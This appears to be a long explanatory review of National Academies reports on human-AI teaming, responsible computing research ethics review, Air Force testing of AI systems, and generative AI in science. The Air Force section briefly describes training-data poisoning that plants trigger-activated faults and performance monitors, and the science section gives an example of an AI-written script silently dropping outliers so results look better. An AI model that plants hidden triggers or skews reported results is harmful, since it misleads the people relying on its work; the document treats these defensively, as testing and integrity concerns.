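The Academies' warnings about people have held up better than their expectations of AI. The committee said that people are not independent judges of a machine's advice. Experiments since 2022 support this, finding that people often fail to tell good advice from bad, even when the machine is much more accurate than they are. The committee's call to measure the whole team, not just the software, also looks right, because GPT-4's own score of 92 percent would have been a poor guide to how physicians performed when using it.

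The committee's assumption that AI needs a human partner mainly because it is brittle and inadequate in new situations now looks dated. The less true that is of a task, the more likely the person is to be the weaker partner, and in those cases the combination performs worse than the AI alone. The committee also argues that people should be in charge for ethical and practical reasons, which does not depend on average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in high-stakes work, a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth including even if the average score falls.

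Most of the experiments also have a person review one answer at a time, as the operators in the 2022 report do. AI agents now complete long, multi-step tasks, and the reviewer sees only the result. The Air Force is planning for such agents, which will require new doctrine, training and permissions, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026).

The 2026 review was itself done this way. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted 1,955 results, while Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules in advance and checked samples. A second AI system from another company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. This is a sensible division of labor, but the human checks were small, at 30 papers for each stage. If a mistake affected one paper in a hundred, a sample of 30 would have only about a one in four chance of including it.

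## The 2022 report on responsible computing research

The doctors and air crews in those experiments used AI tools that other people had designed. Some failures of such tools begin with the data, goals and tests that researchers choose long before the tools reach users. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) is a consensus report on how researchers, and the institutions that fund and publish their work, could prevent harm from such failures. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, requested the study, which covers all of computing, though many of its examples involve AI.

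### What ethics boards leave out

US universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on people before it begins. The boards grew out of a 1979 federal report written in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Their job is to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal policy, they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR*.

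A team that pays volunteers to test a stress sensor needs approval from an institutional review board. A team that trains similar software on existing data may not need it, because many boards do not count the study of an algorithm as research on people. The board would not ask in either case whether employers might later use the technology to spy on their staff.

### How research leads to harm

The committee traced harm to four sources. One is the social setting in which a technology is used. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a pediatrician who treated children in foster care found that medical record systems were designed as if every child had a stable parent or guardian to contact.

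Another source is the limits of human ability. The National Academies committee doubted that people can reliably supervise automated systems, and *Human-AI Teaming* raises the same doubt. The committee quoted the researcher Ben Green, who said that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms create "a false sense of security". People also use systems in conditions their designers did not expect. A flaw in some versions of Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard, became a safety problem for hospitals because manufacturers had built those versions into many medical devices.

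Design choices are the source of problems that researchers control most directly. Researchers often train systems on whatever data are easy to get, and in one test voice assistants made 30 percent more errors with some nonnative accents. They also choose the objective function, the quantity that a system learns to maximize. Software that schedules shifts for maximum efficiency may give workers unpredictable hours even if it works as intended. Better design choices can reduce harm, as in a tool that Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago described for deciding which defendants to release before trial. Its developers used convictions for serious offenses and ignored those for minor ones, where police have more discretion and bias can have more influence. The tool made almost identical release recommendations for Black and white defendants.

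The last source is poor engineering, when developers neglect established methods for building robust systems.

This account explains well how harm can arise, but it relies on examples and expert presentations, so it cannot show which source causes the most harm. Many of the examples also involve decisions by employers, police forces or product teams. The committee acknowledged that researchers cannot prevent all such misuse, but argued that they know their methods best and should state clearly what those methods can and cannot do.

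### Values and social settings

The National Academies committee chose to offer researchers a vocabulary rather than an ethical checklist. The vocabulary distinguishes two kinds of values. *Intrinsic values* matter in themselves, and the committee listed six: autonomy, well-being, equality, justice and legitimate power, the self-determination of groups, and a thriving natural environment. *Instrumental values*, such as privacy, safety and transparency, matter because they help people achieve the intrinsic ones.

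A phone app that records who has been near whom, for example, can help health officials trace an infection. Privacy seems to conflict with public health here, and the two are hard to compare directly. The committee would ask what privacy and public health each contribute to the intrinsic values. The app may protect well-being, but a central record of people's contacts could threaten their autonomy and give officials illegitimate power. Asking this makes the disagreement clearer and may suggest a compromise, such as keeping less data. It does not settle how much autonomy a given gain in health is worth, and the committee did not claim that it could.

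The committee took the *sociotechnical* approach from social science, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. For example, facial recognition is technically image recognition applied to faces, but it is very different socially because the researchers who developed it collected photographs of people who had not agreed to take part, and because police can use it to track someone. An expert in computer vision might not notice this difference, so the committee wanted social scientists on research teams from the start.

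### The recommendations

The committee made eight main recommendations, most with several parts. The table groups them by the people who would have to act.

| Addressee | Recommendations | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Work with ethicists, social scientists and affected people; pursue socially useful projects; state the limits and risks of code, data and models; record design assumptions; advise the public |
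| Universities and other research organizations | 2, 3, 4, 8 | Teach ethics within computing courses; provide expert advisers; count work on social effects toward promotion |
| Funders | 2, 3, 5, 8 | Pay for outside experts; require applicants to address ethics; recruit qualified reviewers; ask for updates in project reports; test which methods work |
| Conferences, journals and professional societies | 3, 4, 6, 8 | Publish ethics guidelines and judge papers by them; train reviewers; set criteria for releasing risky code, data and models |
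| Government | Conclusion 3 | Establish policies and regulations against harmful uses, with advice from researchers |

The committee discussed government only in a conclusion because its statement of task did not allow it to make recommendations on regulation. It also advised companies, although it could have advised only NSF and other federal funders.

The National Academies committee made two unusual choices. It told funders not to require a separate ethics section in proposals, since applicants would treat it as an add-on. It also preferred advisers whom researchers could consult as a project develops, like the statistics consultants many universities already employ, rather than asking universities to create another central review of research projects.

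The committee admitted there was "little if any empirical data" on whether its proposals would work, and asked funders to evaluate their own changes after about five years. It pointed to a few early experiments, including one at Stanford University that does require a separate statement.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Stanford experiment began with a rejected grant application. As the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked in an email that review boards look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society, and he turned her remark into a plan. They and their colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020. The ESR has power because the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

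It works as follows:

1. Applicants write a statement of at least a page. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how their design will reduce those risks.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
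4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and asks some teams to respond or revise.
5. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which has the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small projects, panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned, but they suggested ways to reduce a risk for only six. Several researchers complained about this imbalance, and one in medicine wanted more help judging whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks.

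Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and 23 of the 35 answered. Of those, 58 percent said the process had influenced their project's design. That figure may overstate how many designs changed, since people may call a project influenced because they thought harder about it. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something specific they had changed, and six more were at an early stage and expected some effect. One team working on sensors in buildings reconsidered its main research question and made privacy the focus. The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few researchers had chosen the grant program because it included the review.

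### A proposal for AI tutors

One of the large proposals shows how a stated risk can change a design. Six faculty members wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. Their statement said that the tools would make teachers more effective, and would teach without a teacher only where no human was available. The panel asked three questions:

| Panel's concern | Researchers' answer | Change to the project |
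|---|---|---|
| Schools might use the tutors to replace teachers | Research suggested that teaching jobs were among the least at risk | The design would assume a teacher in the room |
| The data might represent only well-served students | A team member who specialized in inclusive education would lead this work | The team would test the tutors on diverse groups |
| The tutors might neglect students who are likely to drop out | The project would study this problem | The team would consult experts on educational equity |

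The third and least obvious concern is that the tutors, which were to learn how to keep students engaged over the long term, could neglect the students at greatest risk of dropping out. Suppose a tutor can give extra help to only 100 students, and that this help raises the chance of finishing a course from 70 to 85 percent for one group and from 20 to 30 percent for another. A system that maximizes the number who finish will help the first group, because 15 more students will finish instead of 10. The second group will get no extra help, but the overall completion rate will still look good.

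The panel accepted all three answers. The first two led to commitments an outsider could check, but the third, a promise to consult experts, does not stop a tutor from neglecting weaker students. The team could have agreed to report completion rates separately for students at high risk, or to give those students' success more weight in training. It is also unclear who would have checked the commitments, because the ESR was still arranging for researchers to report on them each year.

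Other teams promised less. One team, which was developing a workplace stress sensor, first said only that it would take privacy seriously. After the panel objected, the team committed to explaining its privacy protections in every paper. These explanations might influence other researchers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff could ignore them.

### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the statement did not count toward the page limit and authors received little official guidance. The National Academies committee later recommended that conferences provide space for ethics within the main page limit. This would treat ethics as part of the research but leave less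 room for technical results.

The requirement produced 1,898 statements that year, and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyzes all of them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues report in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) that in 2021 the conference adopted ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. Conditional acceptance gives reviewers leverage because authors must make changes to be published.

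Much less happens when a paper is rejected. Nishi and colleagues studied another major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. They found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They could trace 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two texts:

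| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49 percent |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34 percent |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17 percent |

The changes in the last group included removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. The researchers read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after rejection.

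The 17 percent figure leaves out accepted papers, whose authors had the most reason to comply, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it does not measure how well ethics review works overall. Some flags may have been mistaken or concerned work that was already careful, and a change does not prove that the flag caused it. The figure is still the best available evidence on what happens once reviewers lose their leverage, and it supports the committee's view that researchers should consider ethics from the start of a project.

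### Objections and replies

Critics worry that researchers will treat such reviews as paperwork. The ICLR results support them, and so does one Stanford engineer who called the final round of ESR questions "busy work". But another engineer's team planned to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. That favors the separate statement that the committee advised against, since a few sentences spread through a proposal are easier to write without much thought. The threat of losing money probably matters too, since 37 percent of the Stanford researchers whose proposals passed without revision said they would go through the process again only if they had to.

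The effects of research are also hard to foresee. A panel reviewing early work on image recognition might not have predicted its use by police. Bernstein and colleagues concede that their panel could approve a health care algorithm that later proves racially biased, as the care-management algorithm did. They reply that a panel can still catch risks that the researchers missed, which it did in most of the small projects. In a later case, a team that planned to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realized while writing its statement that the tool could help someone make poisons. The team promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed for stronger safeguards. But the published evaluations do not show how often the risks that panels identified came true. The committee's advice to keep reporting on ethical issues during a project is useful here, because some effects become visible only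 as the work proceeds.

Some researchers fear that panels will stop valuable work. At least one Stanford panelist wanted to veto several projects, and an engineer argued that troubling technologies need more study because someone will build them anyway. The ESR supported every proposal in its first year, but that record doesn't show whether anyone avoided a controversial topic to escape review. The ESR's founders argue that researchers can seek money elsewhere, which is true when only one grant program uses the process but would be much less so if every funder adopted it.

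Reviewers may also lack the right expertise. At ICLR, usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and an author told Nishi and colleagues that computer scientists had focused on one aspect and missed the larger picture. Stanford's panel draws on fields from anthropology to medicine, but it also makes mistakes. It asked one team how it would share research on sea levels with nearby indigenous communities, then dropped the point when the researchers explained that being close to an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level change more. Researchers can correct an uninformed question when they talk with the panel, but an author whose paper is rejected may never get the chance.

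### What happened after the report

Stanford still runs its review. By November 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel had identified bias as a risk in 80 percent of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

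Conferences now flag many more papers. At ICLR, the number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the problem remains. This would take little effort and would restore some of the lost leverage. They also propose an ethics review before researchers submit the full paper. This could have a larger effect, but conferences would have to examine projects that may never lead to a paper.

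NSF had the greatest power to spread the committee's ideas. Its applicants must already describe the broader impacts of their work, but according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. In August 2024, in connection with the research ethics section of the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF asked the public how it could include ethical, social, safety and security risks in its instructions and reviews. Stanford HAI suggested extending the existing broader impacts section to cover harms and adding one or two suitable reviewers to each panel. This is close to what the committee recommended and would cost less than a separate process.

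In April 2025 NSF announced that it was terminating grants that did not fit its new priorities, including grants on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. The committee had deliberately included diversity, equity and inclusion in many of its recommendations rather than making a separate one. Applicants who follow the committee's advice closely may therefore find it harder to win NSF support.

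## The 2023 report on testing AI-enabled Air Force systems

The Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command asked the National Academies to examine whether the service could test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions and against realistic threats. A committee led by May Casterline of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University began work in April 2022.

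The National Academies' consensus report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) starts from the question of how to achieve "sufficient confidence" in AI-enabled systems. The committee took its definition of assurance from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. His definition centers on whether the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in a system to authorize its use in specified contexts.

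The committee found that the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, could not test AI with the rigor it applies to aircraft. The department had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, so each project devised its own. The department used little AI at the time. Of the 80 Air Force AI projects that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, listed as of April 2021, 74 were research and development. The committee expected the department's use of AI to grow quickly.

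Two of the report's main examples of good practice are NVIDIA's work on self-driving cars and Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and used AI to find objects in drone video. Casterline works for NVIDIA, and another committee member, the retired general Jack Shanahan, had led Maven. Both knew the details well but were not neutral judges of these examples.

### Why aircraft tests do not suit AI

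The Air Force normally tests an aircraft in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check that it is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, typical crews use it in conditions close to combat to find out whether it can do its job. It then goes to an operational unit if it passes, or back to the engineers if it fails. This works because the design stays mostly the same, written requirements specify what to measure, and the service has spent 70 years building test ranges and training test crews.

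A machine learning model, by contrast, can get worse without anyone changing it if the data it receives in use stop resembling the data it was trained on. This is called distribution shift. A model trained without data from freezing weather may fail in winter, and dirt on a sensor can slowly degrade a model's results. Developers then need to retrain the model, and testers need to test it as a new product.

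The National Academies committee followed a hypothetical AI system through the existing process and found that the process broke down at the end. After the final test, an operational unit would take over the model but have nobody trained to monitor, retrain or recertify it. Retraining is unlike replacing a worn part with an identical one, because it always produces a different model.

Testers also find it harder to generalize from tests of AI. If an aircraft handles well at 400 and 500 knots, engineers usually have good physical reasons to expect the same at 450. Chad Bieber of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said at the committee's preparatory workshop in June 2022 that testers do not understand AI well enough to predict its behavior between two tested points. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems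 Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarizes the workshop.

Requirements are also a problem. Project Maven had no formal performance requirements for its models, so its team and the users agreed on when a model was good enough by comparing it with what the users already had. That is reasonable for a new technology, but it gives later testers no fixed standard. Longstaff warned of the opposite danger, that testers who stick to narrow requirements may reject a system that is better than anyone expected.

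The committee sometimes overstated how different AI is. Its summary describes systems that keep learning and changing in use, but the committee acknowledges in a later chapter that most models do not learn by themselves after release. Developers train, test and then deploy each version, so testers can examine it before anyone uses it, if they can work fast enough.

### What 300 clean tests prove

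The committee did not say how many tests are enough, because the answer depends on the risks, the urgency and what users will accept. Statistics can at least show how much a given number of tests proves.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, testers look for the failure rate that would leave only a 5 percent chance of a perfect record:

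(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent trials, all without failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim that the model fails at most 1 percent of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so ordinary testing cannot verify a target failure rate of one in a billion.

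The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers collect 30 images on each of ten flights. If the weather on a flight determines whether the model gets all 30 right or all 30 wrong, the testers have effectively run ten trials, not 300. The upper bound is then about 26 percent.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If all 300 took place in clear weather but a fifth of real missions are in fog, a model that fails half the time in fog will fail on at least 10 percent of missions, despite its perfect test record. Harper's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* quotes Jon Elliott, a Pentagon test official, as saying that driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track is not a suitable model for testing AI. A truck's axle wears similarly on most roads, but an AI system can fail on the first mile of a new road if it encounters an unfamiliar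 object.

Retraining weakens the evidence too, because the 300 clean trials were of the old version. The new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well. To support the same claim from scratch, testers need 300 new trials for each version, or 15,600 a year if the developer updates the model weekly. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. If a developer submitted 52 such versions in a year, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one passed.

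A long record in service has the same limits. Thomas Strat of the aircraft company DZYNE Technologies told the workshop that one of its autonomous aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours for the military without a mishap caused by AI error. If each hour counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the rate is 6 such mishaps per 100,000 hours. But the aircraft had been in use since 2016, and any major change to its software in that time would restart the count.

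### Testing that continues in use

The committee wanted testing to continue for as long as a system is in use, in a repeating cycle:

1. Record what the model receives and what it does.
2. Detect when its performance falls.
3. Retrain it on the new data.
4. Test the new version in both the old and the new conditions.
5. Deploy it and keep recording.

In an interview with Federal News Network, Casterline said retraining should keep pace with changes on the ground, and the Air Force's step-by-step tests were too slow for this. The committee made an exception to the emphasis on speed for weapons and other systems that can lead directly to lethal effects. It agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that these systems need a short operational test before every substantive update, possibly in a simulator.

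For other updates, the committee expected the amount of testing to depend on how much had changed. In Maven, later versions usually needed less testing than early ones. Statistics can justify this if testers compare the versions directly by running both on thousands of recorded inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the two agree on all of 3,000 independent inputs, they probably differ on no more than 0.1 percent of such inputs. An upper bound of 1 percent on the old version's error rate then becomes about 1.1 percent for the new one, with slightly less confidence. If they disagree on 40 inputs, people need to examine only those 40. The method works for small updates in familiar conditions, but it provides little evidence about performance in a new environment.

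Jane Pinelis, who worked on AI assurance at the Pentagon, told the workshop that testers should replace one big test at the end with smaller, more frequent tests in many settings. Such tests are good at detecting that a model has become worse, but less good at showing that failures are rare, because testers can combine the results only if the model and the conditions have stayed about the same.

Car companies already run a similar cycle, but they can usually send data from their vehicles to a central computer. An air base in a war may have no reliable connection, so the committee thought some retraining and testing would have to happen in the field. People there would have to make difficult judgments with little time. The Air Force would also have to plan the recording equipment early, since Bieber warned that adding it to finished software might change how the software runs.

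The committee wanted designers, testers and users to work together much more closely than they do on aircraft. This helps testers measure what matters to users, but people who have helped build a system may be reluctant to fail it. Maven partly guarded against this by testing each model on data its vendor had never seen.

The committee also called for a "more risk-tolerant" test culture. That makes sense for software that sorts images for an analyst, who can correct its mistakes, but it is harder to defend for weapons. The committee's rule on lethal systems is much more cautious.

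### Leadership, staff and data

The committee concluded that nobody below the secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. The colonel who served as chief of AI test and operations did not have it. The committee therefore recommended appointing a general or senior civilian as a "champion" for AI testing, with a budget and the power to act for the secretary and the chiefs.

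To show that this could work, the National Academies committee cited an earlier Academies study that had recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation. The Air Force chose General Ellen Pawlikowski, and the committee considered the result a great success. Pawlikowski chaired the Academies' Air Force Studies Board when the 2023 report came out, so the committee's assessment was hardly independent. The argument for a champion is still sound, because the changes involve several commands that do not answer to one another.

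The Air Force did not know how many of its people could test AI. The committee recommended surveying their skills, then training people at every level and tracking experts throughout their careers. It doubted the service could build a large enough workforce within five years. Jacob Martinez of the 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron told the workshop that industry pays more than the Air Force can, and suggested two- to three-year paid internships for recent graduates.

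The committee also found that the Air Force collected huge amounts of data but seldom stored them in a form that AI developers could use. It recommended investing in data storage, computing power and simulation. Funding rules made this investment harder because many test units charge their customers for each job. Marshall Kendrick, who works with one of these units, said that it is difficult to solve a new problem when a unit needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything.

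Air Force testers were skilled at judging how pilots use a cockpit, but they had no standard way to measure how well people work with AI. The committee recommended developing such measures during design and using them throughout a system's life, including measures of whether users trust the system for good reasons. Some mishaps with Strat's aircraft happened when operators distrusted the AI and intervened, for example during a landing. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University suggested having a person secretly play the part of the AI so that researchers can study the team before the software exists.

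### Deliberate attacks

Random trials are also weak evidence of how a model will perform against an enemy who chooses the conditions. A model may pass 300 of them and still fail in a situation that an attacker has prepared. Nathan VanHoudnos of the Software Engineering Institute told the workshop that an attacker may try to make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing.

Bruce Draper of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, said that a computer network is usually easier to attack than the AI connected to it, so network security should come first. The committee agreed and found that much of the published research assumes an attacker has full access to the model, access that the Air Force's normal protections should prevent.

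Network security does not stop every attack, however. An enemy can use camouflage or other deception without touching a computer. Someone who tampers with the training data may also plant a fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The National Academies committee concluded that testers cannot try every trigger. It recommended monitors that detect falling performance during use, and wanted testers to check these monitors by deliberately making a model fail. Such monitors can limit the damage, but only after something has started to go wrong.

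The committee said that defenses are typically designed for known attacks and may fail against new ones, and that making a model harder to fool often makes it less accurate in ordinary use. It asked the Air Force to fund research on this trade-off. It also recommended an independent red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team would work under the AI testing champion, so its independence would depend partly on that person's willingness to accept unfavorable findings.

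### What followed

In 2023 the committee noted that the Pentagon's operational test office had not published formal guidance on testing AI. The office published guidance in December 2024 in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued another guidebook, on developmental testing of autonomous systems. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explains that manuals set requirements for programs and guidebooks describe how to meet them.

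The 2023 report may have helped, but the operational test office was already reviewing its guidance and had told the committee it was working on AI. The new documents also separate developmental from operational testing, although the committee had found no clear boundary between them for AI.

In March 2025, *Safe and Effective*, a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the Pentagon provide shared simulation tools, bring users and developers together early, and require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. The first two recommendations closely match the committee's 2023 advice.

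Pentagon-wide policies do not show what the Air Force itself did. It may have acted on some of the recommendations without announcing it, so "unconfirmed" in the table does not mean "rejected".

| What the committee called for or found missing | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal guidance on testing AI | Published for the whole Pentagon in 2024 and 2025 |
| Developers, testers and users working together | Partly visible in the Air Force's DASH experiments, where programmers and crews tried out new tools together |
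| Standard measures of how people work with AI | DASH measured speed and the quality of plans; a service-wide standard is unconfirmed |
| Shared simulation tools | CNAS still listed this as a need in 2025 |
| A senior champion for AI testing | Unconfirmed |
| A survey of AI skills and a tracked workforce | Unconfirmed |
| An independent Air Force red team for AI | Unconfirmed |

### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

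The office that wrote the new manual soon lost most of its civilian staff. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gives Congress and the defense secretary a second opinion on the military services' own tests. In a memo dated May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By that count, the order cut the total by 52 percent and the civilian staff by 63 percent. CBS News reported that the office had 118 civilians before the order, which would make the civilian cut 75 percent.

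Hegseth wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The memo ended contractors' support within seven days unless officials asked for a review, The Washington Times (2025) reported. CBS News found that the cuts also affected the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied the office with technical expertise.

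In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the services still run their own tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, others said weapons might reach troops sooner but without critical independent oversight.

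The test office now oversees fewer programs. Senator Warren's office calculated in a letter to the Pentagon that the number had fallen by 37 percent. Another letter from her office (2026) cited a news report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 percent. Neither figure counts AI-enabled weapons separately. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter to Congress dated June 30, accompanied a briefing on the reorganization.

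AI testing was already short of people before the cut. In 2023 the committee wrote that the operational test office lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its AI plans across the Pentagon. The office now has a manual to apply, but its staff is less than half its previous size.

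## Generative AI and scientific integrity, 2024 to 2026

Scientists also have to decide how closely to check AI, because many now use language models to analyze data and write papers. In May 2024 the National Academy of Sciences' journal, PNAS, published advice from 24 experts whom the academy had helped to bring together. Blau, Cerf and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, set out five principles and asked the National Academies to create a council to keep the advice current.

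### Who wrote the statement

Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, and Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania convened the group. It met online in November 2023 and at Sunnylands, an estate in California, in February 2024, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI in Research Recommendations Released by Experts Convened by NAS-APPC-Sunnylands*. Korsen (2024) reports in *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* that an academy endowment supported the retreat.

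The authors included physicists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a former dean of Harvard Law School. Nine of the 24 authors disclosed relevant interests. Vinton Cerf worked for Google, and Eric Horvitz and Mary Gray for Microsoft. John Hennessy was a director of Google's parent company, and Tom Mitchell owned shares in several companies that develop AI.

The editorial represents only its signatories' views, and no journal, university or AI company has to follow it. But it builds on consensus reports, including *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, which calls on researchers to consider ethics before a project starts.

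### The five principles applied to one paper

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reading program raised test scores at 40 schools. A language model writes the analysis script, then drafts the paper and its reference list.

The first principle is *transparent disclosure and attribution*. The researcher should name the model, version and settings, and make clear which ideas and passages came from the model. If the model repeats someone's published idea without credit, the researcher has to find and cite the source. Disclosure also helps others repeat the study. If the model wrote a script, other scientists can rerun it without the model, but if the model analyzed the data directly, they can repeat the analysis only while the model still exists.

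The second principle, *verification*, makes the researcher accountable for every number and inference in the paper. If scores rose by an average of 4 points at 38 schools and fell by 16 at the other two, the true average gain is 3 points, but a script that drops the two schools as outliers will report 4. The script will run without an error message, so the researcher has to read it to notice the omission. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, a guide for computational biologists, would prohibit asking a chatbot to "remove outliers to make the trend clearer". It also advises scientists to process data only with scripts that others can audit.

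The third principle, *documentation of AI-generated data*, matters if the model fills in missing scores. The researcher must label those values so that nobody mistakes them for real test results. The label has to stay with the data, because another team may later combine them with data from other studies without reading the original paper. Under the biologists' guide, which is stricter, researchers could not use generative AI to create or change primary data at all.

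The fourth principle, *a focus on ethics and equity*, is the broadest. Before giving pupils' records to a company's chatbot, the researcher would need to consider privacy and consent, and should check whether the analysis works equally well for different groups of pupils. Blau and colleagues also included a rule that nobody should use AI in peer review, funding or career decisions without careful human oversight.

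The fifth, *continuous monitoring, oversight and public engagement*, is mostly a task for institutions. An individual can do little more than report what went wrong, for example by publishing the outlier mistake so that others know to check for it.

Several of these duties are hard to carry out unless the companies that build the models help, so Blau and colleagues addressed them too:

| Principle | What they ask of model developers |
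|---|---|
| Disclosure and attribution | Publish details of the training data, keep old models available for replication, and work on ways to trace sources |
| Verification | Admit what the model cannot verify, and state well-calibrated confidence |
| Documentation | Label artificial data used in training, and watch for problems when models learn from other models' output |
| Ethics and equity | Respect privacy, consent and intellectual property, and promote equal access |
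| Monitoring | Improve accuracy, attribution and explanation |

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, claims a model makes with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. A researcher could then concentrate on the doubtful claims. The request for long-term archives may be the most useful for replication, but a company gains little by maintaining a model its customers no longer use. The statement also asks companies to publish information about training data, much of which the leading companies treat as a trade secret.

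### The proposed council

"Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI" proposed that the National Academies establish a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science. With the participation of AI users and developers, the council would study how scientists use AI, watch for new ethical problems and threats to scientific norms, and regularly update its guidance. The model was the Academies' Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust, which is still active. Like that body, the new council could advise but not enforce.

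The Academies do not appear to have set up the council. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), an official overview published in September, cites the group's 2024 work but does not mention a council.

The closest match is a new standing committee, which was still being formed that month. According to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, it will hold public sessions on reproducibility, authorship, transparency and peer review. A small group of experts will then write issue papers, based partly on those sessions, on questions such as how to assign credit when an AI system contributes to a result and how much disclosure is necessary. The Academies are paying for the work themselves.

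These are the right questions, but the committee can do less than the body proposed in 2024. Its issue papers cannot contain consensus recommendations, and its task does not include issuing regularly updated guidance. Meanwhile, journals and universities have written their own rules.

### Disclosure and invented references

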